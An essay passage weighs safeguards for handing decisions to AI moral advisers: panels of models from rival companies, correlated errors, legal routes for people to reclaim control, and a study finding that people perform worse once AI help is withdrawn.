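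A more direct way to deal with shared leans is to use several different advisers, which Fisher and colleagues listed as a way to approximate neutrality. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require leading models from rival companies to agree before any handover. If three models each had a 10% chance of endorsing a bad plan, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three endorsing it would be 0.1%. If they made the same errors, the chance would still be 10%. He assumes that the companies' models have different values, but similar training could make them agree for the wrong reasons.

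Someone also has to decide which advisers to include. A panel of models from three American companies would offer less moral variety than one that included a Confucian and a Catholic adviser. Requiring the advisers to agree usually favours existing arrangements, because those continue when the advisers disagree.

Being able to reverse a decision limits the damage when the other safeguards fail. Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to include a legal process for people to take back control. He also says that keeping power in human hands isn't automatically safer, since people have also locked in harmful institutions for long periods. But keeping every decision open is itself a moral choice, and people who had abolished slavery, for example, would not want to make it easy to bring back.

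A legal right to take back control is also of little use if people can no longer exercise it or no longer want to. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. These were short tests of skills other than moral reasoning, so they are weak evidence of what years of moral advice would do. Still, a society that wants to keep its decisions reversible has a reason to keep practising reflection without AI.

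A society could ask some groups to reflect with different advisers, or with none, and compare their conclusions before making a permanent choice. Differences between the groups would show people where to look for a bias they can't see when everyone has the same adviser. They would not show which group was right, since the groups without AI might have missed good arguments.
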